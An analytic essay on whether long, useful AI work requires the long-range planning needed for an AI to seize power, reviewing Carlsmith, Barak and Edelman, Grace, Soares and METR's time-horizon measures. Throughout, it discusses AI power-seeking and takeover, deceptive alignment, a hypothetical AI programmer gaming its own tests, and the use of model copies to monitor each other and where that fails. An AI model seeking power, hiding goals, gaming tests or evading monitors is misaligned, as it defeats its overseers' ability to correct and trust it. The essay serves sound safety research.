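# Planning horizons of useful tasks and of power acquisition by AI

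## Useful tasks, seizing power and the three things called a horizon

An AI agent is a system that pursues an objective over many steps with little human direction. It runs a program, reads the result and picks its next action. One agent might spend a week repairing the code for a bank's payment system. Automatic tests show it where the faults are, and if a fix makes matters worse, it goes back to yesterday's version. The bank's engineers want the repair to work and will help if it stalls. Another agent might try to get lasting control of the bank's computers, and much else, against people who would switch it off if they noticed. It cannot practise under real conditions, these people change what they do in response to its moves, and one detected move may end the attempt.

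Both agents need to write good code, but writers on AI safety disagree about how much else they have in common. Some think that taking power requires a kind of planning that ordinary work does not, so people could give a great deal of long and valuable work to agents that have no prospect of taking over. Others reply that an agent able to finish long, difficult work will also be capable of the dangerous planning. A third group thinks the comparison rests on a mistaken premise, because an agent could gain power without a long plan. "Power acquisition" here ranges from getting resources, access or influence beyond what an agent is given for a task to the extreme case in which humans can no longer take them back.

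### From useful power to a reason to seek it

The usual reason to expect an agent to seek power is instrumental convergence, a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. Certain intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal. An agent charged with curing a disease and one charged with running a shipping line would both do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch them off. If so, one can predict some of what an agent will pursue without knowing its final goal. Carlsmith wrote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that power is "almost by definition" useful for accomplishing objectives.

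Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims. The first is that certain things, including power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue those things. The third, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is stronger than either. It says that many agents would pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The paper gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's own goals. Thorstad still would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

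In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more favorable to the thesis but proves a limit to it. Tarsney models an agent with random goals making choices in a decision tree, and shows that several formal versions of power are convergent goals. But no such version ranks every pair of options the agent might face, so in many situations knowing that power is useful doesn't help an observer predict what the agent will do. The prediction is more precise for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

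Carlsmith also came to think that the 2021 report had left the step from "useful" to "pursued" too vague. In an essay of February 2025, Carlsmith broke it into conditions. The agent has to choose its behaviour by planning, stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and have power-seeking plans among those it considers. Some part of what guides it has to concern outcomes in the world, far enough ahead that there is time both to gain the power and to use it. And the attempt has to come out better, by the agent's own standards, than the best thing it could do instead. One can write that last comparison as

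p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, S is the value it places on succeeding (less whatever it dislikes having to do on the way), F is the value of trying and failing, and N is the value of the best course that involves no attempt.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her firm's payment system and take about $10 million, and who thinks she has a 50% chance of success. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and will have to live abroad under another name. If she fails, she may go to prison. At even odds, the theft makes sense for her only if success would improve on her present life by more than failure would worsen it, which is a hard condition to meet if she likes her job. As the probability of success approaches 1, the prospect of failure stops affecting the decision. This is roughly why, on Carlsmith's account,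 the older arguments could omit such detail, since they concerned a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways.

What an agent can do and what it is disposed to do are separate questions, but ability affects disposition through p, the agent's estimate of its chance of success. An agent that is bad at long plans against opponents, and judges its own abilities accurately, will have a low p. Its weakness therefore makes an attempt both less likely to succeed and less worthwhile to the agent.

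### Agentic planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith's 2021 report also supplied two terms for the ability itself. A system engages in agentic planning when it chooses actions using a model of how they lead to an objective, and then carries out the plan. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and takes it. MuZero, a program that learned its own model of games such as chess and Go and used it to plan moves, also qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A language model that merely writes a decent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't use that plan to choose its output.

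An agent has strategic awareness when its model of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent how gaining or losing power over humans would affect its aims. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and whether it uses the same knowledge when it makes plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, fails this test however many moves ahead it looks, because it models only the game.

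Neither definition specifies how far ahead an agent must plan. Carlsmith states that an agentic planner's objectives need not be long-term, so an agent could have full strategic awareness and plan only for the next five minutes. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith judged that existing agents already met several of the conditions, at least weakly: they could plan, act on their plans, carry them through and aim at outcomes. Carlsmith found it harder to tell whether their search included plans for gaining power and whether their goals reached far enough into the future.

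### Three horizons

The word "horizon" causes a good deal of confusion here, because it can stand for at least three quantities.

Task length is the time a skilled human would need to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has gone before.

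The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent works out the consequences of its actions when choosing among them, and the goal horizon is how far into the future outcomes still matter to it. Carlsmith's 2025 essay calls the goal horizon a "time horizon", the term METR uses for the difficulty of a task. Other writers combine these quantities. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, written in 2022 by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, calls a goal long-term if it requires planning on the scale of a world takeover, measured in time, complexity and the number of agents involved.

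The three horizons can have very different lengths in the same system. Suppose a system translates an old accounting program into a new programming language in an hour, a job that would take a good engineer a month. (The speed is an illustration; METR's "several times faster" is a much smaller factor.) It makes a change, gets an error message, and fixes the error, which exposes another fault. The system has to keep track of everything it has tried, which makes the job long in METR's sense, but at each step it works out only what its next edit or two will do. The job ends when the new program passes its tests, and the system's choice of edits doesn't depend on anything that happens later, such as whether the firm prospers or whether somebody deletes the system. The task length is a month, the planning horizon is a couple of edits, and the goal horizon ends at delivery.

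The three camps disagree partly about whether real month-long jobs are often like this. The example shows only that one quantity can be large without the others being large. The opposite combination also occurs. Someone who pays into a pension by standing order has a goal thirty years away but does almost no planning for it. A goal horizon can also lengthen without anyone intending it. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that its designers want to be harmless, but that ends up with a version of harmlessness that covers harm in the distant future.

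An agent with a short planning horizon cannot find a plan whose benefits appear only after fifty moves, unless each step happens to look attractive on its own. A short goal horizon instead weakens the agent's reason to seek power. If an agent has ten minutes to finish a piece of code, as in Carlsmith's example, extra computing power might help in principle, but the agent may not have time to break into anyone's servers and then use them. The goal horizon needed to make an agent dangerous therefore shrinks as agents get faster at gaining and using power.

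### The argument and what it concludes

With the terms in place, the argument that divides the three camps is short:

1. Seizing power takes plans that run long, face opponents who adapt, and forgive few mistakes.
2. Useful work does not take plans of that kind.
3. So agents can be useful without being able to seize power.

The first premise is close to a common view. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report says that AI systems may end up outside anyone's control if they develop abilities that include evading oversight and executing long-term plans.

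Premise 2 lists three features, and the argument needs them to occur together. Plenty of useful work has one of them. Developing a drug takes years, a lawsuit has an opponent, and surgery leaves little room for error. A defender of the premise can reply that useful work seldom has all three at once, whereas a takeover always does. This reply is fair for single jobs, but weaker for a single general agent that does all of these jobs well, since such an agent might be able to combine the skills they require.

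The conclusion is also ambiguous, and its three readings differ greatly in strength. Read literally, it means only that a system can be useful without being able to seize power. This follows from the two premises, but a translation program is enough to make it true. The more interesting question is how much of the work people want done can be done by systems without that ability. In 2025, Carlsmith thought people could probably get a large amount of useful cognitive labour from AI systems that lack the dangerous traits, including systems concerned only with the near future, though the 2021 report had stressed how many valuable tasks seem to require strategically aware planning.

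On a stronger reading, agents become very useful before they become able to take over. That needs an extra premise about the order in which training produces the two abilities, which premises 1 and 2 do not supply. If this reading is right, people could for a time use capable agents to work on making their successors safe. Evaluators have relied on something like this reading in practice. In November 2025, METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* called an OpenAI coding model a low-risk improvement with respect to the automation of AI research and the uncontrolled spread of copies of a model. One reason was the model's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was in line with the existing trend. Such a judgement goes out of date as the trend continues, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

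The strongest reading is that the gap is permanent. Barak and Edelman come closest to this, but they accept for the sake of argument that someone may build "long-term AI", which pursues strategies over years. They doubt that it would have a significant advantage over humans working with "short-term AI", whose products (a bridge design, a piece of software) people can judge at once on their own merits. On this view a balance of power lasts, and it could last even if some agents learned to plan a takeover.

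Those who think useful AI can do without long-range strategy accept both premises but disagree about how much follows from them. Those who think long useful work brings the dangerous ability with it deny premise 2, at least for the most valuable work. They can also argue, without denying premise 2, that training an agent to do a job well may produce the ability even if the job does not require it. The bare claim would still hold, but neither kind of gap could then be inferred from what the work requires.

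Some people reject premise 1 because they think an agent could gain power without a long plan. It might gain power quickly, or people might hand power over to it a piece at a time. If that is right, the bare claim may still be true of translation programs, but this argument no longer supports it, and an agent that can repair the bank's codebase may already plan far enough ahead to be dangerous.

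## The case that useful AI can do without long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman wrote the fullest defence of the view that people can have extremely useful AI without building systems that outplan them. They respond to what they call the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own and end up destroying much or all of humanity. They expect AI to surpass humans within a few decades in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also grant that someone will build a "powerful" system, meaning a single system that performs far better than all of today's humans across many fields.

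Loss of control, they argue, requires two hypotheses:

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They argue against the second hypothesis, which one could call the dominance hypothesis, and don't dispute the first. If the dominance hypothesis is true, a company or country that uses only AIs with short-term goals will be at a severe disadvantage against one without that restriction. Loss of control requires this hypothesis to be true because a hostile AI would face people who already have short-term AI to find the holes in their software, monitor other AI systems and design whatever they need. If those people are roughly a match for the hostile AI, they keep control.

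Barak and Edelman count work as short-term if people can judge the product at once, however many hours it took. A mix of stocks to hold for one week qualifies, but a strategy for maximising a company's market value over ten years does not. The design of a bridge that must stand for decades also qualifies, because engineers can test how much load it can bear before anyone builds it.

Research fits the scheme less well. One reader of the essay pointed to the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove it, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Mathematicians could judge the finished proof on its merits, but they had no comparable way to judge the decision to spend years on that approach.

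### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman illustrate the dominance hypothesis with two imaginary firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely.

An AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and may suggest one, but a human decides. The adviser has to explain its suggestion in terms of a measure people understand. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase the firm's market share.

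An AI chief executive would choose a firm's whole strategy. The individual steps might not improve anything measurable, nobody could summarise why the strategy was good, and the firm would benefit only if it kept following the strategy for years. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The move is right because the program has a good answer to each of the opponent's replies, and to each reply after that, so the only full explanation may be a tree of moves too large for anyone to read. The firm's owners would have to follow such advice without understanding the reasons for it.

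Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games. They also doubt that sensible boards would trust them, given how much people disagree even about human chief executives. Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT, and people still argue about whether Jack Welch was a success. Barak and Edelman can't rule out an AI chief executive with a superhuman "gut feeling", but they saw nothing in deep learning up to 2022 to support the idea.

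The thought experiment is harder on the AI chief executive than it needs to be. Boards usually have options between blind trust and no trust. They could let an AI system set prices for a year, then give it a budget, and judge it by its results, much as they judge people. If a firm run by AI kept beating its rivals, their caution would lose them business. The thought experiment therefore shows only that boards would need to see an advantage before accepting an AI chief executive, not that they would refuse one.

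Chess is an awkward precedent for the human firm. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman admit in a footnote that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Presumably humans no longer improved on what the engines could do alone.

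Three months before their essay, Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, asked in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* how much having a human on the team holds back a human-AI team in other kinds of work. Grace argues that an AI agent should always be compared with a person who has the latest AI tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022 with an image generator.

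Agents keep some advantages over humans using tools. There may be no tool that does the same job. An agent also always knows the final goal, and it doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. Grace thinks the lost time matters mostly for brief, fast tasks. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally will do better at the supermarket than someone who has to get out a calculator, but not when buying a house, because a few seconds don't matter for such a large decision. On this account, human firms would lose at high-speed trading long before they lost at strategy. This is a plausible guess, but it assumes that humans can still tell good strategic advice from bad.

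### Why looking further ahead may not pay

Barak and Edelman make six claims against the dominance hypothesis. The most important to their argument is the first, that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. Over a few days, a large numerical weather model predicts far better than simple rules. Further out, its errors grow until it does no better than the average for the time of year, which takes hardly any skill to look up. They expect economies and politics to behave similarly, since both involve many people who are hard to predict. Past a certain point, a superhuman forecaster and a competent one would both have to rely on the same rule of thumb.

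Even much better measurement can extend such a limit only slightly. Suppose any error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. A forecaster who measures ten times more accurately can then see 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6, days further ahead, and one who measures a thousand times more accurately gains only about 20 days. Barak and Edelman's argument requires only that human societies have this sensitivity to small initial differences. They don't claim that societies meet the formal definition of chaos.

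Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They think many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill removes, and that humans are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They acknowledge that these predictions need to be more precise, for example about whether AI gets credit for being better calibrated or more patient than people. Still, forecasters can test the prediction about geopolitical events, unlike most claims in this debate.

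The most important objection to the argument from unpredictability is that a planner can influence outcomes without being able to forecast events. A farmer who can't predict next year's rain can still dig a reservoir. Similarly, a planner can gather money, computing power and allies without knowing what will happen, because they are useful in most futures. Wealth and technology can also compound, whereas the weather varies within fixed bounds. If two firms start out equal and one grows by 12% a year and the other by 10%, after thirty years the first is about 1.7 times as large, even if neither ever planned more than a year ahead.

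This shows that large long-run advantages don't require elaborate long-run plans, but not that the AI firm would get them. People with short-term AI can dig reservoirs too, and they grow just as fast if their yearly decisions are as good.

Opponents also object that in a contest one needs only to plan better than the other side, not well in absolute terms. Grace expects little room for improvement over humans in chaotic systems but a great deal in competitive tasks, where the value of skill depends on how good the opponent is. Barak later granted much of this in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), published on Windows on Theory, the same blog as the 2022 essay. Barak wrote that a player with a significant advantage in intelligence could predict the opponent's strategy (though not its random choices) and could use moves that the opponent doesn't know exist. This is close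 to the "three-dimensional chess" that the earlier essay had doubted. Barak's answer is that more computing power should produce more intelligence, so defenders need to have more of it than attackers and to use it wisely.

A reader of the 2022 essay objected that a hostile AI needs to find only one such strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists. This is a fair objection to the essay's title, but Barak and Edelman claimed only that the dominance hypothesis is unlikely.

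### What the Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman also look for diminishing returns among people. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to good long-range decisions, the people who make such decisions would come from the top 0.1% in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above average. They use Dal Bó and colleagues' figures on Swedish men, whose scores come from army entrance tests.

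| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
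| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. In a normal distribution, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean is about the 80th percentile, and 1.2 is about the 88th. Grace cites similar findings: people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians score only slightly higher than everyone else.

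These figures show who gets a job, and they are weak evidence of how much ability helps once someone has it. Medical schools choose students largely by their marks, while boards and voters also care about contacts, charm and years of loyalty. Barak and Edelman reply that firms pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. That may be true, but the table gives some reason to think that it does help. Among heads of firms, average scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85. If larger firms demand longer-range decisions, this is the opposite of what the argument implies.

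The larger problem is extrapolating from people to AI systems. Nearly everyone in the Swedish data lies within three standard deviations of the mean, and these systems may lie far outside that range. Similarly, differences in how fast couriers can run probably explain very little about which delivery firms succeed, but that does not mean a lorry gives a firm no advantage.

Grace anticipates a version of this reply, that humans are too alike for their differences to tell us much, and disputes it with figures from chess. The best players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, while the distance from random moves to amateur play may be anywhere between 400 and 2,800. So human skill covers a good part of the scale. But these figures only cover play up to the level of good human players, and the question about AI is how far play can improve beyond that. In chess it could improve a lot.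 Computers reached the level of the world champion in 1997 and kept getting better until human partners could no longer help them.

Barak and Edelman would answer that leading a country is not like chess, because the world is too unpredictable for that much extra skill to be useful. They may be right, but then their case depends on the argument from unpredictability, and the Swedish scores add very little to it.

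### Borrowed skills and the limits of scale

Their second claim is that even if long-term AI turns out to be stronger, people may be able to extract its skills and use them in systems that have only short-term goals. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish did something similar. They used some ideas from AlphaZero without training Stockfish by reinforcement learning, the method of trial, error and reward that produced AlphaZero, and by 2022 Stockfish was beating programs trained that way. Barak and Edelman add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it in a few terms.

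If this generalises, any trick that a long-term AI discovers soon becomes available to its human opponents. This fallback works best when people can check the result, as with finding a flaw in a program. It works worst for the AI chief executive, because Barak and Edelman defined that system's strategies as having no compact explanation. A winning position in chess may likewise have no short proof, unlike a sudoku solution, which one can check in a minute. So the fallback covers engineering, where they already expected short-term AI to do well, but is weakest for strategy, where they would need it. It is a separate question whether people can instead split strategic work into short steps and check each one.

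The third claim is that "scaling laws" may govern how well AI systems perform for a given amount of data and computation. Some early writers on AI risk feared a system that rewrites its own code and gets better at doing so each time, without limit. If performance depends mainly on hardware, rewriting soon stops helping, and the system must acquire more machines to keep improving, as human developers do.

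That is a reason to doubt that one system will suddenly leave all others behind, but only a weak reason to doubt the dominance hypothesis, because the same laws apply to both short-term and long-term AI. Even if there is a limit somewhere above us, progress below it could be very fast. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) reported that capabilities were still improving exponentially, and that the curve might even be bending upward as developers began to use AI to speed up AI development.

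### What training rewards

The remaining three claims concern the way developers make AI systems. The fourth is that reinforcement learning gets exponentially harder as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent gets its reward only after *H* steps, and at each step there is a probability *q* that it makes a move from which it can't recover. It then reaches the reward with probability

(1 − *q*)^*H*

If *q* is 1%, the agent succeeds about 37% of the time when the task has 100 steps, but only about once in 23,000 attempts when it has 1,000. The agent learns from its successes, so the longer task gives it almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess allows few legal moves and because the program could return to an earlier position and try something else, which nobody can do in a merger or a war.

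This was a reasonable argument in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games. Since then developers have used it to train language models on entire programming and mathematics problems, and they sell the resulting models as agents for jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. Barak's own example from 2026 is an OpenAI model that refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A summary of the model's reasoning filled 125 pages.

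This could happen even if the formula holds, because an agent that begins as a good language model makes fewer fatal moves. If *q* falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises from one in 23,000 to 37%. Many mistakes in software also aren't fatal, since the agent can read the error message and try again. Developers can reward partial progress too.

However, these workarounds are easier to use in programming than in politics. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AlphaZero trained in hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to complete a similar loop of practice and improvement, because errors on the road are dangerous. They think agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long horizon in the open world will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". So Barak and Edelman's fourth claim was wrong as a forecast of how long AI's tasks could become,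 but it may still hold for work that allows no practice.

The fifth claim is that there will be powerful AI systems whose training rewards them only for what they do over a short span. The standard example is a language model that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Barak and Edelman argue that working on the job would give such a system too little material to learn long-range strategy later. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year, whereas future AI systems will train on about a trillion. They equate this with 5 million years of reading, but by their own figures it is about 500,000, which still supports their argument.

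Developers still begin with next-token prediction, but later training can reward an agent for the outcome of a long job. This weakens the fifth claim but does not overturn it, because the reward still usually depends on a product that someone can check, such as a program that passes its tests. In Barak and Edelman's terms, making such a product is still a short-term objective, even if it takes many hours.

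A harder case is an AI whose overseer rewards each action immediately, according to how good the action's long-term consequences look. In a discussion of the essay, Edelman accepted that this might be a middle ground between short-term and long-term AI, though it seemed closer to long-term. Edelman was puzzled by the suggestion that such an agent would disempower humans when it had the chance but would not plan ahead to do so.

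The sixth claim is that a long-term goal can reliably emerge from short-term training only if it has some causal or statistical connection to what the training rewards. Barak and Edelman describe an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Later, its users also let it write the tests for its future work. It could write one faulty test now, accept a low score, and collect easy rewards from then on. Barak and Edelman think it wouldn't, because its training rewarded it for each task separately and never for a total over many tasks.

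GPT-3, an early language model, is a real example of useful AI without long-range strategy. It learned to predict human-written text one token at a time. It did not write "blah" over and over, as a model that optimized the overall predictability of its text could do. The first few repetitions would be surprising, but after about ten the next would be nearly certain.

Some objectors think an AI could acquire a long-term goal in another way. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, called it "deceptive alignment". A system that acquires an arbitrary long-term goal during training may then perform well so that training doesn't change the goal and the system can pursue that goal once people are using the system. A very wide range of long-term goals would lead to the same good performance. The commenter thought that, of the six claims,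 only the one about extracting short-term skills was relevant to this possibility.

One can reply that the sixth claim does bear on it, but protects less than it appears to. The hidden goal is causally connected to the training reward, because the system earns the reward in order to keep the goal. But nearly any long-term goal could have that connection, so requiring one rules out very little. Barak and Edelman allowed in a footnote that short-term training might accidentally produce long-term goals "for subtle reasons", and guessed that avoiding this would be easier than giving a system with long-term goals the right ones. They also insisted that loss of control needs such goals to emerge every time. That follows if the danger is that all powerful systems have them, but not if a few systems with hidden goals could do the damage while everyone else relied on systems without them.

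### How much goal-directedness buyers would want

Grace defends a version of the view that could hold even if long-range planning is useful. Grace says that people who argue that AI is dangerous often conflate two ideas of a goal. A "utility maximiser" always does whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes, so it has some reason to take control of anything that might help. A "weak pseudo-agent" merely tends to bring about a result in the circumstances its designers had in mind. Grace imagines a robot that reliably tidies the house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north", without searching for strange new ways to make houses tidy.

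Both kinds of system are useful, and Grace asks which kind people will pay for. Customers want AI to work out for itself how to reach an objective, since otherwise a person has to. But if a maximiser tends to do harm whenever its objective is slightly wrong, customers will find it troublesome long before it threatens the world. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. So the market may settle on systems that act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They would make strategic plans and forecast what competitors will do, but wouldn't look for ways to control everybody's brains.

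Grace also sees limited demand for AI that cares about the very distant future, because humans often pursue goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead.

Competition, however, favors goal-directed AI. A commenter on Grace's post argued that "be the best possible investor" will make more money than "behave like a human investor", and firms that choose the second instruction may not last. Grace concedes that the market will probably produce more goal-directedness than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. But how much more is an empirical question, and Grace objects that the usual argument for catastrophe leaves it unresolved. The post concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that no one has shown it to be overwhelmingly likely.

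Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and propose to prevent capable systems from acquiring power. They too rely on buyers, arguing that organisations already limit AI's power in their own interest. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, monitoring, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They don't expect a human to approve every action, because that would either turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe competitor.

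This should catch systems that misbehave when the stakes are low, but it offers less protection against a system that behaves well until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect it as well as commit it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, accepts that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, as those of electricity did, but argues that this does not mean AI will remain a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

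### How Barak's view has changed

Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team while teaching at Harvard, and he still thinks that AI need not end up in charge. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), published on Windows on Theory, is a list of claims deliberately stated without hedges, and it includes "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence." But by 2026 his reasons had changed considerably.

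In 2022 Barak and Edelman called it an open question whether AI could devise strategies that people would carry out over years. In 2026 Barak wrote that the model that refuted the unit-distance conjecture was clearly able to "conceive and execute long-term plans". Both statements can be true, because a proof is a short-term product by the earlier essay's standard, and producing 125 pages of mathematics is a different task from devising a ten-year corporate strategy. Still, Barak no longer bases any hope on AI being bad at long-term planning.

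The 2022 argument assumed that boards were too savvy to trust an AI chief executive. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak expects AI systems to become "far more intelligent than we are" and says people may find it hard to resist giving them more control for economic or military advantage. Power could end up with a few companies or with the AI itself, and Barak worries that this is the "default path", which people would have to prevent through laws and checks and balances. In a 2026 comment, Barak allows that handing control to AI might make sense if humanity's only aim were to produce as much energy as possible, as fast as possible, but adds that we don't have to choose that aim. The claim that an AI leader would have little advantage has largely been replaced by the claim that people can decline to appoint one. Barak still describes the future beyond the next year or so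 as "extremely uncertain".

In the technical part of the new argument, Barak argues that current models show "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task, misread it, or break obvious rules to finish it, but it usually doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use one copy of a model to monitor another. Barak compares this to a professor letting one twin supervise the other's exam. That would be very unwise with students, but developers do the equivalent with AI models all the time, and it works because each copy basically does the job it is given. Developers can also run many monitors with different instructions in case one misses something, though the extra monitors wouldn't help if all the copies shared a hidden goal.

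Barak says that two developments would undermine this argument. Models might begin to act in ways that only a persistent long-term goal could explain, and show the same goal whether they were doing a task or monitoring one. Or companies might replace many separate copies of a model, each of which sees only its own job, with a single system that talks to everyone and remembers all of it, which Barak considers a bad idea. Barak does not claim to know that hidden goals won't emerge as models improve, and concedes that testing for them will get harder as models become more aware of their situation.

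## The case that long useful work brings the dangerous ability with it

Other writers have always expected AI to become good at long-range planning, either because developers will build in the ability for its commercial value or because they will get it without trying. Carlsmith gave three reasons in 2021 to expect systems that plan agentically and have strategic awareness. First, many of the tasks people want done seem to need these abilities, or at least to go much better with them. Second, even where a task doesn't need them, training a general planner may be the cheapest way to automate it, much as a table may be flammable only because wood is the cheapest material. Third, the abilities might appear unplanned in any system that becomes good enough at something else, such as predicting text.

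Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. A system that chooses actions using a model of their effects can work in unfamiliar settings that allow little trial and error, such as selling a new product or running a political campaign. Strategic awareness is close to a plain understanding of what is going on. A firm or government that wants help with strategy wants a system that can recognise who holds power and how one might get it. An AI restricted to giving advice would still need to plan, since a good forecaster has to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Many customers also want results rather than advice. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who remarked that people would rather have the money than a good stock tip, and would rather be at their destination than know the best route to it.

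Carlsmith also warns against inferring too much from this. People have often argued that AI will need some ability to do a task because humans use it, and Carlsmith calls the record of such claims "quite poor". In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complicated code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to take high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed with very little big-picture understanding.

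Carlsmith later judged that existing agents do plan, at least weakly, which changes how the example of code looks. This is what we would expect if the argument from usefulness were right. But it doesn't show that useful work requires planning, because developers set out to build agents that plan.

The planning can also be spread across several systems. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term strategy with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts how each plan would affect the firm's earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and the fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four is trying to raise the firm's earnings, but together they do what a strategic planner does. People could fill some of these four roles as a check, though Carlsmith expects pressure to remove them as the systems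 get faster. Carlsmith would be substantially comforted if planners turned out to have no special advantage over other systems. Barak and Edelman make a similar claim about strategy over years.

### Soares's argument from obstacles

Carlsmith's argument allows for exceptions, task by task. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, allows for far fewer. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was answering people who had noticed that language models don't seem to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. AI in 2023 was bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and it also showed little sign of having desires. Soares claims that these are "more-or-less the same fact". The reasoning goes like this:

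1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody can list beforehand.
2. The system therefore can't work out the whole plan in advance, and has to find its way past each obstacle as it comes up.
3. To succeed, it must head for the same target again after every obstacle. If each setback sent it off after something new, it would seldom arrive.
4. Anything that brings about the same outcome from many starting points, and past many obstacles, wants that outcome "in the behaviorist sense".

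Soares defended the second step in an earlier comment with the example of a biologist doing experiments. If a project needs twenty experiments, each with ten possible results, a complete plan would have to cover 10^20 sequences of results, and the planner would have to work out what each hypothetical result would mean for biology. A biologist doing the experiments has to think hard only about the twenty results that occur. On Soares's account, a reasoner is a way of compressing a plan, because the plan can contain the step "do some science and digest the results" only if somebody will be there to digest them.

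This matters for proposals to use AI only as an "oracle", which answers questions and takes no action. Soares expects one of four outcomes if people ask an oracle how to do something very hard. It may find no plan, or it may run out of time and memory. It may produce a plan that involves running another reasoner on the spot, and people would then have to trust that reasoner. Or it may ask for new observations at every step and reply with one action at a time, whose purpose nobody can follow. Barak and Edelman expected boards to reject this last kind of advice, but Soares thinks no other useful kind is available for hard enough problems.

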